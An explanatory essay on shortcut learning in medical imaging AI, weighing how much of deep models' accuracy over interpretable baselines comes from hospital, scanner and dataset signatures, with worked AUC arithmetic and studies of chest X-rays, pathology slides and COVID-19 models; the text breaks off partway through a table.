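# How much of deep models' advantage over interpretable models comes from shortcuts

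## What a deep model's advantage over an interpretable model can consist of

Deep learning methods fit very large mathematical functions to labelled examples. In medical imaging, the input is usually a scan or photograph, and the output is a diagnosis or forecast, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. Deep models often predict better than simple statistical models built from facts a doctor would write down, such as age, symptoms or tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer cells look). The source of this extra accuracy is disputed. It may reflect a real pattern in the body that nobody has described, or an accident of how the data came together, such as which hospital took the scan.

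### The models and how researchers score them

A deep image model passes the brightness of every pixel through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody specifies which features of the image the model should use. Anyone with access can read the trained weights, but hardly any of them correspond to something with a name, which is why people call such a model a black box.

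An interpretable baseline is a simple model whose inputs are all things people can name. It might be a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, or a points score short enough to fit on a pocket card. One hybrid is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts people can name from the image, then uses only those concepts to make its final prediction.

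Researchers usually compare deep and interpretable models by their AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose a model gives two patients with pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It correctly orders five of the six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (it fails on 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged even though the predicted probabilities are different.

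The source of the test cases matters a great deal. In an internal test, researchers score the model on new cases from the same sources as the training data, typically a random share held back from training. In an external test, the cases come from other sources, such as a hospital that supplied no training data.

### The residual and its four possible sources

Suppose a deep model reaches an AUC of 0.85 and the interpretable baseline reaches 0.75 on the same cases. The residual, meaning the part of the deep model's performance that the baseline does not reproduce, is then 0.10. (The subtraction is crude. AUC does not divide neatly among causes, and a deep model that misses something the baseline uses may owe more than 0.10 to whatever else it picked up.) The 0.10 can come from four places:

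1. A nameable feature that the baseline left out. Perhaps smoking history affects the outcome and shows in the image, and nobody gave it to the baseline.
2. An unnamed signal, a pattern that does bear on the outcome and for which people have as yet no concept. Some writers call this an alien insight.
3. A shortcut, such as a mark on the film that happens to be commoner among the ill.
4. An error of evaluation, such as test cases that were also in the training data.

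One residual can contain all four. Suppose the researchers add smoking history and the baseline rises to 0.79. They then discover that some patients have scans in both the training and the test data. When they remove those patients, the deep model drops to 0.83 and the baseline stays at 0.79. At an outside hospital, the deep model scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.79. Only 0.01 of the original 0.10 could still come from an unnamed signal. These numbers are invented, and real residuals can seldom be separated so cleanly, but a research team could carry out each step.

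### Shortcuts, and what people confuse them with

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but falls to random guessing when position no longer matches shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three pass an internal test, so such a test cannot reveal which one the network has learned, and more data of the same kind would not help.

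In medicine, it is more useful to define a shortcut as a cue that a model uses because it predicts the label in the data at hand, though it is not evidence of the condition the model is meant to detect. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, points out that hospitals tend to X-ray their sickest patients with portable machines. A model can gain accuracy by detecting the machine, and if most hospitals follow this practice, it may well pass an external test while still using a shortcut. Conversely, a genuine sign of disease that shows only on sharp images will fail at a hospital with an older scanner. A rule is not suspect merely because no human would use it, since, as Geirhos and colleagues note, people in medicine may hope to improve on human performance.

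Hospital identity can be a shortcut for a medical model, as position was in the stars and moons example. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 100 patients, of whom 40 are ill at A and 10 at B. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at A the higher score. Of the 7,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, it orders 3,600 correctly and 600 wrongly, and ties on the other 3,300. Counting each tie as half correct, its AUC is 0.70, but within either hospital it is 0.5. A site signature is the set of traces in an image that reveal which hospital, scanner or laboratory produced it. One such trace is the laterality marker, a metal letter or token placed in an X-ray's field of view to show left or right. These markers helped a pneumonia model identify hospitals, and the model did surprisingly badly at new ones.

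The literature uses terms for shortcuts loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (named after a horse that appeared to do sums but was watching its questioner) as names for the same phenomenon. But it helps to distinguish some of these terms when working out where a residual comes from.

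A confounder is a variable linked to both the image and the outcome, which makes the two look more directly related than they are. It exists whether or not a model exploits it. In the two-hospital example, the confounder is the hospital and the shortcut is the token on the film. Confounding also occurs without images. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 patients in whom diabetes, the confounder, causes kidney disease and also leads to insulin prescriptions. When they trained a model without the diabetes variable, insulin was the strongest predictor, although it has no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. The model still reached an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new cases.

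A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that bears on the outcome. London's example is tobacco-stained fingers. Stains at age 50 may reliably predict lung cancer by 60, but scrubbing them off will not prevent it. A model that relied on the stains would be using them as a sign of smoking, which raises the patient's risk. Its predictions would be sound wherever smokers have stained fingers, even though the stains do not cause cancer.

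Leakage is a fault in the test in which information about the test cases reaches the training process, so the score is too high whatever the model relies on. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people expanded, renamed and shared image collections, so a team could end up testing a model on images used to train it. Keeping the internal test data properly separate from the training data removes leakage but doesn't address shortcuts.

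### From a residual to deference

To get from a residual to the claim that a model has outrun human understanding takes four premises:

1. The advantage is real.
2. The baseline holds everything relevant that people can name.
3. What remains concerns the condition and not the way somebody collected the data.
4. The advantage will hold where doctors use the model.

The conclusion is that the model knows something people do not, and that people should defer to it.

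Whether a deep model's advantage is real depends partly on whether the data are clean and the comparison is fair. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls machine-learning papers full of tables of tiny improvements, which researchers could get by preprocessing the data slightly differently for some methods or by repeating a run until it gave the result they wanted. A deep model tuned for months will probably beat a regression fitted in an afternoon, and the difference in performance may reflect the extra effort.

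A baseline can be incomplete even when no feature is missing. A linear model can only have risk rise or fall in a straight line with age, and Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, knows of no healthcare model where that is appropriate. A deep model could therefore show a residual advantage over a linear baseline just by fitting a curve to age. A generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve, removes this limit and stays readable. The list of features people can name is also endless, so a study can only show that its baseline contained what the researchers thought of and had on record. That can make the baseline's completeness more or less plausible, but it can't prove it.

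Patterns that come from data collection can describe the data accurately. In the kidney simulation, Carriero and colleagues made the risk of kidney disease rise with age, and made both age and kidney disease increase the chance of being in hospital. They then kept only the hospital patients. In that group, the model associated higher age with lower risk, the opposite of the rule that generated the data. This association was accurate for the hospital patients, since an old person may be in hospital for many other reasons, but it doesn't show that ageing lowers the risk of kidney disease. A common check is matching, which means choosing test cases so that confounders are equally common among positives and negatives, but it only deals with confounders that researchers already suspect.

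Few people have checked whether the advantage will hold in use. Counts gathered by London show that 58% of the cardiovascular prediction models in one large registry had never had an external test, that about 23% of papers on machine learning for health used more than one data set (against about 80% in computer vision), and that 93 of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had no apparent evaluation at more than one site. External validation is still uncommon for newer models. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models trained on broad data for reuse) to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%). Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*,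 reports that radiology still validates AI mainly on controlled data sets, with measures such as accuracy and AUC.

A deep model's advantage over an interpretable baseline is evidence of new knowledge only if the baseline is complete and the advantage comes from information about the disease. Using the model may still be justified without these conditions if the advantage is real and holds up in practice.

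### London: accuracy can be enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended that second, more modest claim in 2019. Medicine already relies on treatments it cannot fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. Acting on confident explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, but trials eventually showed this to be false. London argued that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, demonstrated accuracy is a better reason to trust a model than a plausible explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models puts patients at risk.

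London wanted this permission to be narrow, with regulators limiting each system to specific tasks for which tests had established its accuracy. London also wanted validation on several data sets and prospective trials against standard care. Trials that measure what happens to patients can catch a shortcut that works everywhere but doesn't help doctors, which an accuracy test will miss. For example, a model that detects portable X-ray machines may rank patients well at every hospital in the country and still be no use to a doctor who ordered the portable machine because the patient was so ill.

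In a 2022 article, London emphasised that these conditions are seldom met and that image formatting and routine clinical practice introduce confounders. The article cites a review of 65 randomised trials, in which two-fifths of the prediction tools that had done well in development or validation brought patients no benefit over routine care. This is evidence against using the 2019 argument to justify deploying a model because of its AUC alone.

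*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) agrees with London that trust should rest on validation and on studies of a model's effect in practice, because explanations can reinforce confirmation bias or lead doctors to dismiss a good model whose explanation conflicts with what they know. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, take a middle position. They argue that post-hoc explanations, which approximate a black box's reasoning after the fact, can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. *Critical Engagement* (2025) goes further and calls for models that doctors can follow well enough to challenge, because challenging them improves the doctors' own practice.

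However, explanations are of limited help in tracing a residual. Carriero and colleagues ran a standard explanation method on their kidney model, and it correctly showed that insulin mattered most. The output did not point to the missing diabetes variable, which the researchers knew about because they had written the simulation.

### Rudin: the advantage is often absent

Where London asks what to do about an accurate black box, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that the extra accuracy is usually there. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. When data consist of meaningful features in a table, deep networks and much simpler models often perform about equally well after preprocessing. One of her examples comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to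 predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. (COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, so the example bears on complexity in general more than on deep learning.)

Interpretability sometimes even raises accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. She also argues that if a black box uncovers a hidden pattern strong enough to improve predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. She more or less grants that this depends on whether researchers can build a model that is both flexible enough to capture the pattern and interpretable.

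She suggested two possible mandates. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that a rule of this kind, with the burden of proof on the deployer, would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. The weaker mandate would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would in effect have to publish the residual. The philosopher and lawyer Boris Babic, a sceptic, told Proto (2021) that an interpretable program may match or beat a black box in some situations, but not in all.

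Rudin has since offered a theory of which situations those are. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many data sets admit many different models that predict about equally well. Rudin attributes the effect to noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Noise makes estimates of error more variable, so complex models generalise worse and analysts choose simpler ones. It also enlarges the set of nearly equivalent good models, and a large set is likely to include some simple ones. She repeated the argument in a 2026 talk, which included healthcare among the noisy domains (INFORMS, 2026). She writes that complex neural networks dominate on problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a picture, where the same picture always has the same correct answer.

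Medical imaging includes problems on both sides of her line. Detecting a broken bone on an X-ray involves little noise, like the chair example, while predicting whether a patient will be alive in five years is very noisy. Besides noise, her argument requires that simple functions can approximate the complex ones, which is plausible for raw images only once somebody has found the right quantities to measure. So the theory gives good reason to expect a small residual where the important features are already in a table, and much less reason where the deep model gets the scan as input and the baseline does not. In the second case, the size of the residual depends on whether someone can find and name what the deep model uses, which people occasionally manage. A Duke dissertation, *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, presents a model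 that uses a measure of local asymmetry between the two breasts to forecast breast cancer from mammograms nearly as well as the best available model.

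## Hospital and scanner identity in chest X-rays

The pneumonia model that picked up on laterality markers comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on one hospital's X-rays would work at another, which they believed nobody had yet checked for deep models in radiology.

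The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the films had the label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labeling criteria also differed. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's films from radiology reports counted a film as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospital therefore predicted the label partly because some hospitals had sicker patients and partly because the labeling criteria differed.

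The researchers trained a standard image network of about seven million weights on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films, and on both together. They kept each patient from those two systems entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and held back Indiana for external testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
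|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the joint model did about as well as the model trained there alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH). Its score of 0.931 is therefore not evidence that larger and more varied training data helped, and a doctor using the model at Mount Sinai would get performance closer to 0.805.

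At Indiana the joint model's score fell to 0.815. Both single-hospital models scored lower there, so pooling may have helped, but this is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The joint model's internal score badly overstated how good it was.

### What the hospital alone predicts

After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a rule that ignores the image and scores each X-ray by its hospital's average pneumonia rate in the training data. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

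The number is easy to reconstruct. The rule produces only two scores, high for Mount Sinai and low for the NIH. Call the share of positive films with the high score the sensitivity (*se*), and the share of negative films with the low score the specificity (*sp*). A random positive film beats a random negative one with probability *se* × *sp*. The two tie if both score high or both score low. Counting ties as half,

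AUC = *se* × *sp* + ½[*se*(1 − *sp*) + (1 − *se*)*sp*] = (*se* + *sp*)/2.

The pooled test set had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the rates above, Mount Sinai contributes about 2,869 positives and 5,519 negatives, and the NIH about 265 positives and 21,797 negatives. Sensitivity is then 2,869/3,134, or 0.915, and specificity is 21,797/27,316, or 0.798. Their mean is 0.857. (The small shortfall arises because 34.2% is the rate for the whole Mount Sinai collection. The accuracy figures in the study imply about 35.8% in the test films, which gives 0.860.)

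The same arithmetic shows one way the joint model could have reached an AUC of 0.931. At the 35.8% rate, about 74% of all pairs of one positive and one negative film have the positive from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH. In another 25% both films come from the same hospital, and in the last 2% or so the positive comes from the NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai. If a model ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and ordered the films within each hospital exactly as well as the joint model did, it would get all of the first group right, about 79% of the second and none of the third. Its AUC would also be 0.931. Other rankings could produce the same AUC, so this doesn't prove that the network worked this way. But recognising the hospital, combined with the modest skill that the single-hospital models already had, is enough to reach that score.

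The measured residual depends on whether the interpretable baseline includes the hospital. If the baseline contains only age and symptoms, the residual includes everything the model gains from hospital identity. A baseline that includes the hospital's name scores 0.861, and the joint model scores 0.07 higher.

### Changing only the prevalence

Real hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also built artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the table below, the hospital-only column is calculated from each cohort's rates using the formula above, and the other two columns give the AUCs of the trained networks.

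| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital only | Internal test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals have equal disease rates, the internal and external results are almost identical. As the hospital becomes more predictive of disease, the internal score rises and becomes significantly higher than the Indiana score. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used hospital identity, because the amount of data, the network and the overall disease rate all stayed the same.

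The values in the Indiana column also tend to fall as the cohorts become more skewed, which suggests that networks that had an easy cue learned less about lungs. This decline is less certain because there are only 39 positive films, and the interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the one for the most skewed cohort (0.552 to 0.730).

### Why removing the markers would not be enough

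To use the hospital as a shortcut, a network has to recognise it from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (both above 99.9%), and for 737 of 771 Indiana films.

Laterality markers were one of the strongest cues. They sit in the corner of the film, and their look and position vary from hospital to hospital. (Researchers who studied COVID-19 models later tested this directly by swapping markers between images.)

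Cropping out the markers or painting over them may not stop a network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per film were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each of the 100 films they examined had at least 21 such regions. The grid comes from the network's last layers, where each region also carries information from the pixels around it, so the count probably exaggerates how widely the evidence is spread.

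Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, cut a square out of the centre of each film in four public chest X-ray collections and trained networks to name the collection from the square alone. With squares of 128 by 128 pixels, accuracy was 99.4%. With 8 by 8 pixels it was still 73%, where guessing would give 25%, and a network could tell two of the collections from the other two 99.6% of the time. A token in the corner of the film can't explain these results. Zech and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

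Using films from a single hospital doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as another cue. The researchers found out how the films differed only when they looked through them by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm films with inverted colours (air appeared white) and distinctive text, which anyone comparing the two kinds of film side by side would have noticed.

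### Later chest X-ray models

Compton and colleagues found that adding training data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). They drew pairs from their four collections, used nine different labels, and compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on both. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among four groups: ill and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals. It fell in these cases even though half of the test groups came from the added hospital.

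In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the groups that a rule that sorts films by hospital would get right and fell for the groups it would get wrong, as a hospital shortcut should produce. Discarding films until the disease was equally common at both hospitals improved on the unbalanced version in 45 of the 47, but the balanced version beat the network trained on one hospital in only 33.

How hard the disease is to see may also matter. An enlarged heart was easier to detect than pneumonia in these data. Adding data from another hospital nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network is less likely to rely on the hospital's identity when the disease is easy to detect.

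*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly uneven results. The network performed comparably to radiologists on an internal test, with an AUC of 0.93 for fractures. Its fracture AUC was only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections, close to chance, yet on the second it still reached 0.95 for fluid around the lungs and 0.91 for an enlarged heart. A second model, trained on the same films with boxes drawn around each abnormality, scored 0.67 and 0.78 for fractures on the outside collections, so differences in how the outside hospitals labelled fractures can't explain the whole drop. But the second model also used a different network and larger images, and small fractures are easier to see at higher resolution, so the boxes may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also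 did not establish which cue the first model had been using.

Newer models start from much larger training sets, and many learn from radiology reports as well as images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these models, MedCLIP, by attaching simple classifiers to its frozen layers. One of the data sets came from a single Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. In the training X-rays, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was more than seven times as common on the Philips scanner as on the other. In the test X-rays, 78 of the 82 pneumothorax cases came from the Philips scanner, so sorting by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

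The classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.875 overall, higher than its AUC on either the Philips films (0.801) or the others (0.852). The pneumonia study found the same pattern. For an enlarged heart, which was about equally common on the two machines, the overall AUC of 0.905 fell between the two scanners' scores (0.893 and 0.917). This is roughly what one would expect if scanner identity helped the classifier detect pneumothorax but not an enlarged heart. The evidence is thin, because one of the pneumothorax scores rests on four cases. Pedersen and colleagues also looked at where in the network its confidence rose, but could not tell whether the cue was diffuse scanner noise or an "R" marker that appears on the films from one make.

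*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 public image models released between 2020 and 2026. For a given chest X-ray, it examines which others each model represents as most similar. On average, two models shared fewer than one in ten of these nearest neighbours. Their agreement depended more on the X-ray's source collection and view angle than on the patient's condition. No model matched two radiologists' judgements of clinical similarity significantly better than chance. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier built on such a model could still learn to ignore where an X-ray came from.

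### Site signatures on pathology slides

Microscope slides of tumours also carry traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories cut, fix, stain and scan tissue differently. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of data from many hospitals. Networks identified the contributing site with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the networks' accuracy. After standard methods had evened out the colours, networks could still identify the site with AUCs above 0.85.

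Howard and colleagues then measured how much the site signatures had been adding to predictions by comparing two ways of splitting the slides. The usual procedure splits them into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, so slides from the same hospital end up in both the training and test sets. The alternative kept each hospital's slides together in one part. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the usual split, 51 became harder to predict under the alternative and 20 (36%) were no longer detectable. AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across all 58 features tested.

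The losses were very uneven. Predictions of genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides dropped from 0.798 to 0.507, while predictions of tumour grade and the main tissue types, which pathologists can see for themselves, hardly changed. Genetic mutations are the most interesting case because pathologists cannot normally see them on a slide, so a successful prediction looks like it uses a signal nobody has named. Most of the mutation predictions that the group re-examined from its own earlier work held up, including those for *TP53* in several cancers and *BRAF* in bowel cancer. Others did not, such as *RHOA* in head and neck cancer, which fell from 0.733 to 0.470. Some of these mutations are rare, so chance may account for part of the decline.

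Training a network for a medical task doesn't make it forget the site. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from the same archive, contributed by more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers, managed more than 86%. (That network had learned from slides in this archive, which probably helped.)

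Pathology software increasingly relies on foundation models that convert small patches of a slide into lists of numbers, called features, which others use to train classifiers. If the features contain information about which hospital a slide came from, every classifier trained on them can use it. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark that measures this problem using 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

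PathoROB's main measure is a robustness index, which measures whether the patches a model places near a given patch resemble it in biology or merely come from the same centre. Scores near 1 mean that biology dominates. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, with models trained on more data tending to do better. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which introduced an earlier form of the index, traced errors in classifying cancers to patches of other classes from the same centre, so the signatures affect diagnoses, at least on benchmark data.

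In the newest results, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training raised the index for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing scores to around 0.9. The models' ability to separate biological classes changed comparatively little. Kömen and colleagues had already found that corrections applied after training also considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it.

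### From recognising a machine to relying on it

A network that can recognise which hospital an image came from may not use that information in its predictions. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied recognition and use separately in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back, which shows, among other things, how much oxygen the blood carries. The researchers compared four machines of the same commercial model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy or faulty sensors.

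For the diagnostic tests, they used calf images from two of these machines, covering 153 patients with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) and 142 healthy volunteers. They first corrected the images for every machine fault they knew how to remove. A network could still tell the machines apart perfectly (AUC 1.0), and it reached 0.98 from patches 3 millimetres across when it had all the wavelengths. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

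The team then varied how strongly illness was linked to the machine in the training data, from 0 (no link) to 1 (all the patients on one machine and all the healthy volunteers on the other). At 1, the networks' predictions depended entirely on the machine. Bias was already evident at 0.25. If half the participants in a study are ill and each machine scans half the participants, 0.25 means that 62.5% of the people on one machine are ill and 37.5% on the other. Such an imbalance could easily arise when two clinics pool their patients. The two machines were different hardware versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

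When illness was equally common on both machines in the training data, the networks performed about equally well on each, and their accuracy held steady however the researchers mixed the test cases. The networks' early layers still contained information identifying the machine, but it no longer had much effect on the diagnosis.

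## COVID-19 imaging models that learned which dataset an image came from

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams unintentionally confounded disease with data source by taking COVID-19 images from one source and comparison images from another. Bender and colleagues did this deliberately in their most extreme test, taking all the patients from one photoacoustic machine and all the healthy volunteers from another.

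Laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce in early 2020, but X-ray machines were widely available, so a model that could detect the disease on a chest X-ray looked useful. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were hard to get, and most teams took theirs from a single public collection on GitHub, whose curators had gathered images from scientific papers and websites. The teams took X-rays without COVID-19 from older collections, such as the NIH's. Many of the resulting models had reported accuracies above 95%.

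### When the collection gives away the label

All the positive films come from one source and all the negative films from another, which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicts the label perfectly. The difference could be the lettering on the film, how a clinic positions its patients, or how the file was compressed.

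In the pneumonia study, a rule that used only the hospital to make its predictions had an AUC of 0.861. Here, a rule that used only the source of the film would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, and so an AUC of 1.0. No deep model can therefore outperform an interpretable baseline that includes the source of the film.

Remedies for milder confounding also fail when source and disease coincide exactly. Compton and colleagues could discard films until a disease was equally common at both hospitals, but that requires some ill and some healthy people at each. Other methods train a network so that the source can't be identified from its internal features, but in this case the disease can't be identified from them either. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three researchers worked, that techniques for reducing weaker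 associations fail when the association is perfect.

Some of the differences between sources were obvious. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that several teams took their X-rays without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A network could tell the two groups apart by the size of the ribcage.

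An internal test can't expose any of this, because the held-back films come from the same two sources as the training films. An earlier version of the study by Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), lists 15 papers on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays and how each tested its model. Fourteen used the same sources for training and testing, and one of those tested on the training films themselves. The remaining paper tested its model on a source that wasn't in its training data, and the model correctly identified only 40% of the people without COVID-19 as negative.

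### Identifying the collection with the lungs blacked out

The first warning came in April 2020, when Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from with the lungs hidden, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They shrank each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a 300-by-300-pixel square in the middle, which covers 69% of a square image. They then trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to identify the dataset from what remained.

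The four collections were the NIH's, Stanford's CheXpert, the children's films, and 144 films from the GitHub collection. For every pair of collections, the AUC for identifying a film's collection from its edges was between 0.928 and 0.999. Maguolo and Nanni cite a lower AUC, 0.76, for a well-known network that detected pneumonia on whole NIH films, with the lungs visible.

The network had the most trouble with the GitHub films, assigning only 88 of the 144 to the correct collection. The high AUCs came mostly from how rarely it assigned other films to the GitHub collection. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the GitHub films have no common look because doctors all over the world uploaded them. If so, a COVID-19 model trained on them may have learned what NIH films look like and classified everything else as COVID-19.

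Their second experiment fits this. With the centre still black, they trained the network to separate GitHub films from two of the other three collections, then took the negative test films from the third. A fair test should give an AUC of 0.5, since the lungs are almost entirely hidden. The AUC was 0.68 when the NIH films were left out of training, 0.62 for the Stanford films and 0.36 for the children's films. The last figure is worse than guessing, probably because the children's films looked even less like the adult negatives in the training data than the COVID-19 films did. The other two are above 0.5, so taking negatives from a new source had not removed every cue outside the lungs.

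Maguolo and Nanni recommended that anyone reporting results on such data also report how well a model does by detecting the source alone, which would make the source part of the baseline. A later study, *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, ran a similar test on the diagnostic task by removing the lungs from the films. The networks' accuracy barely changed, and in some cases a network given films without the lungs did better than one given only the lungs.

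### Half the performance lost on the other dataset

A network that can recognise a collection from the edge of the film might still diagnose from the lungs when it has them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained COVID-19 models in the manner of the published ones and took them apart. They used two datasets, each with separate sources for the two classes:

| | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
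|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub collection: 408 films of 262 patients | NIH, one American hospital: 112,120 films of 30,805 patients |
| Dataset II | Several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain: 1,596 films of 1,015 patients | One hospital in Valencia: 96,270 films of 63,939 patients |

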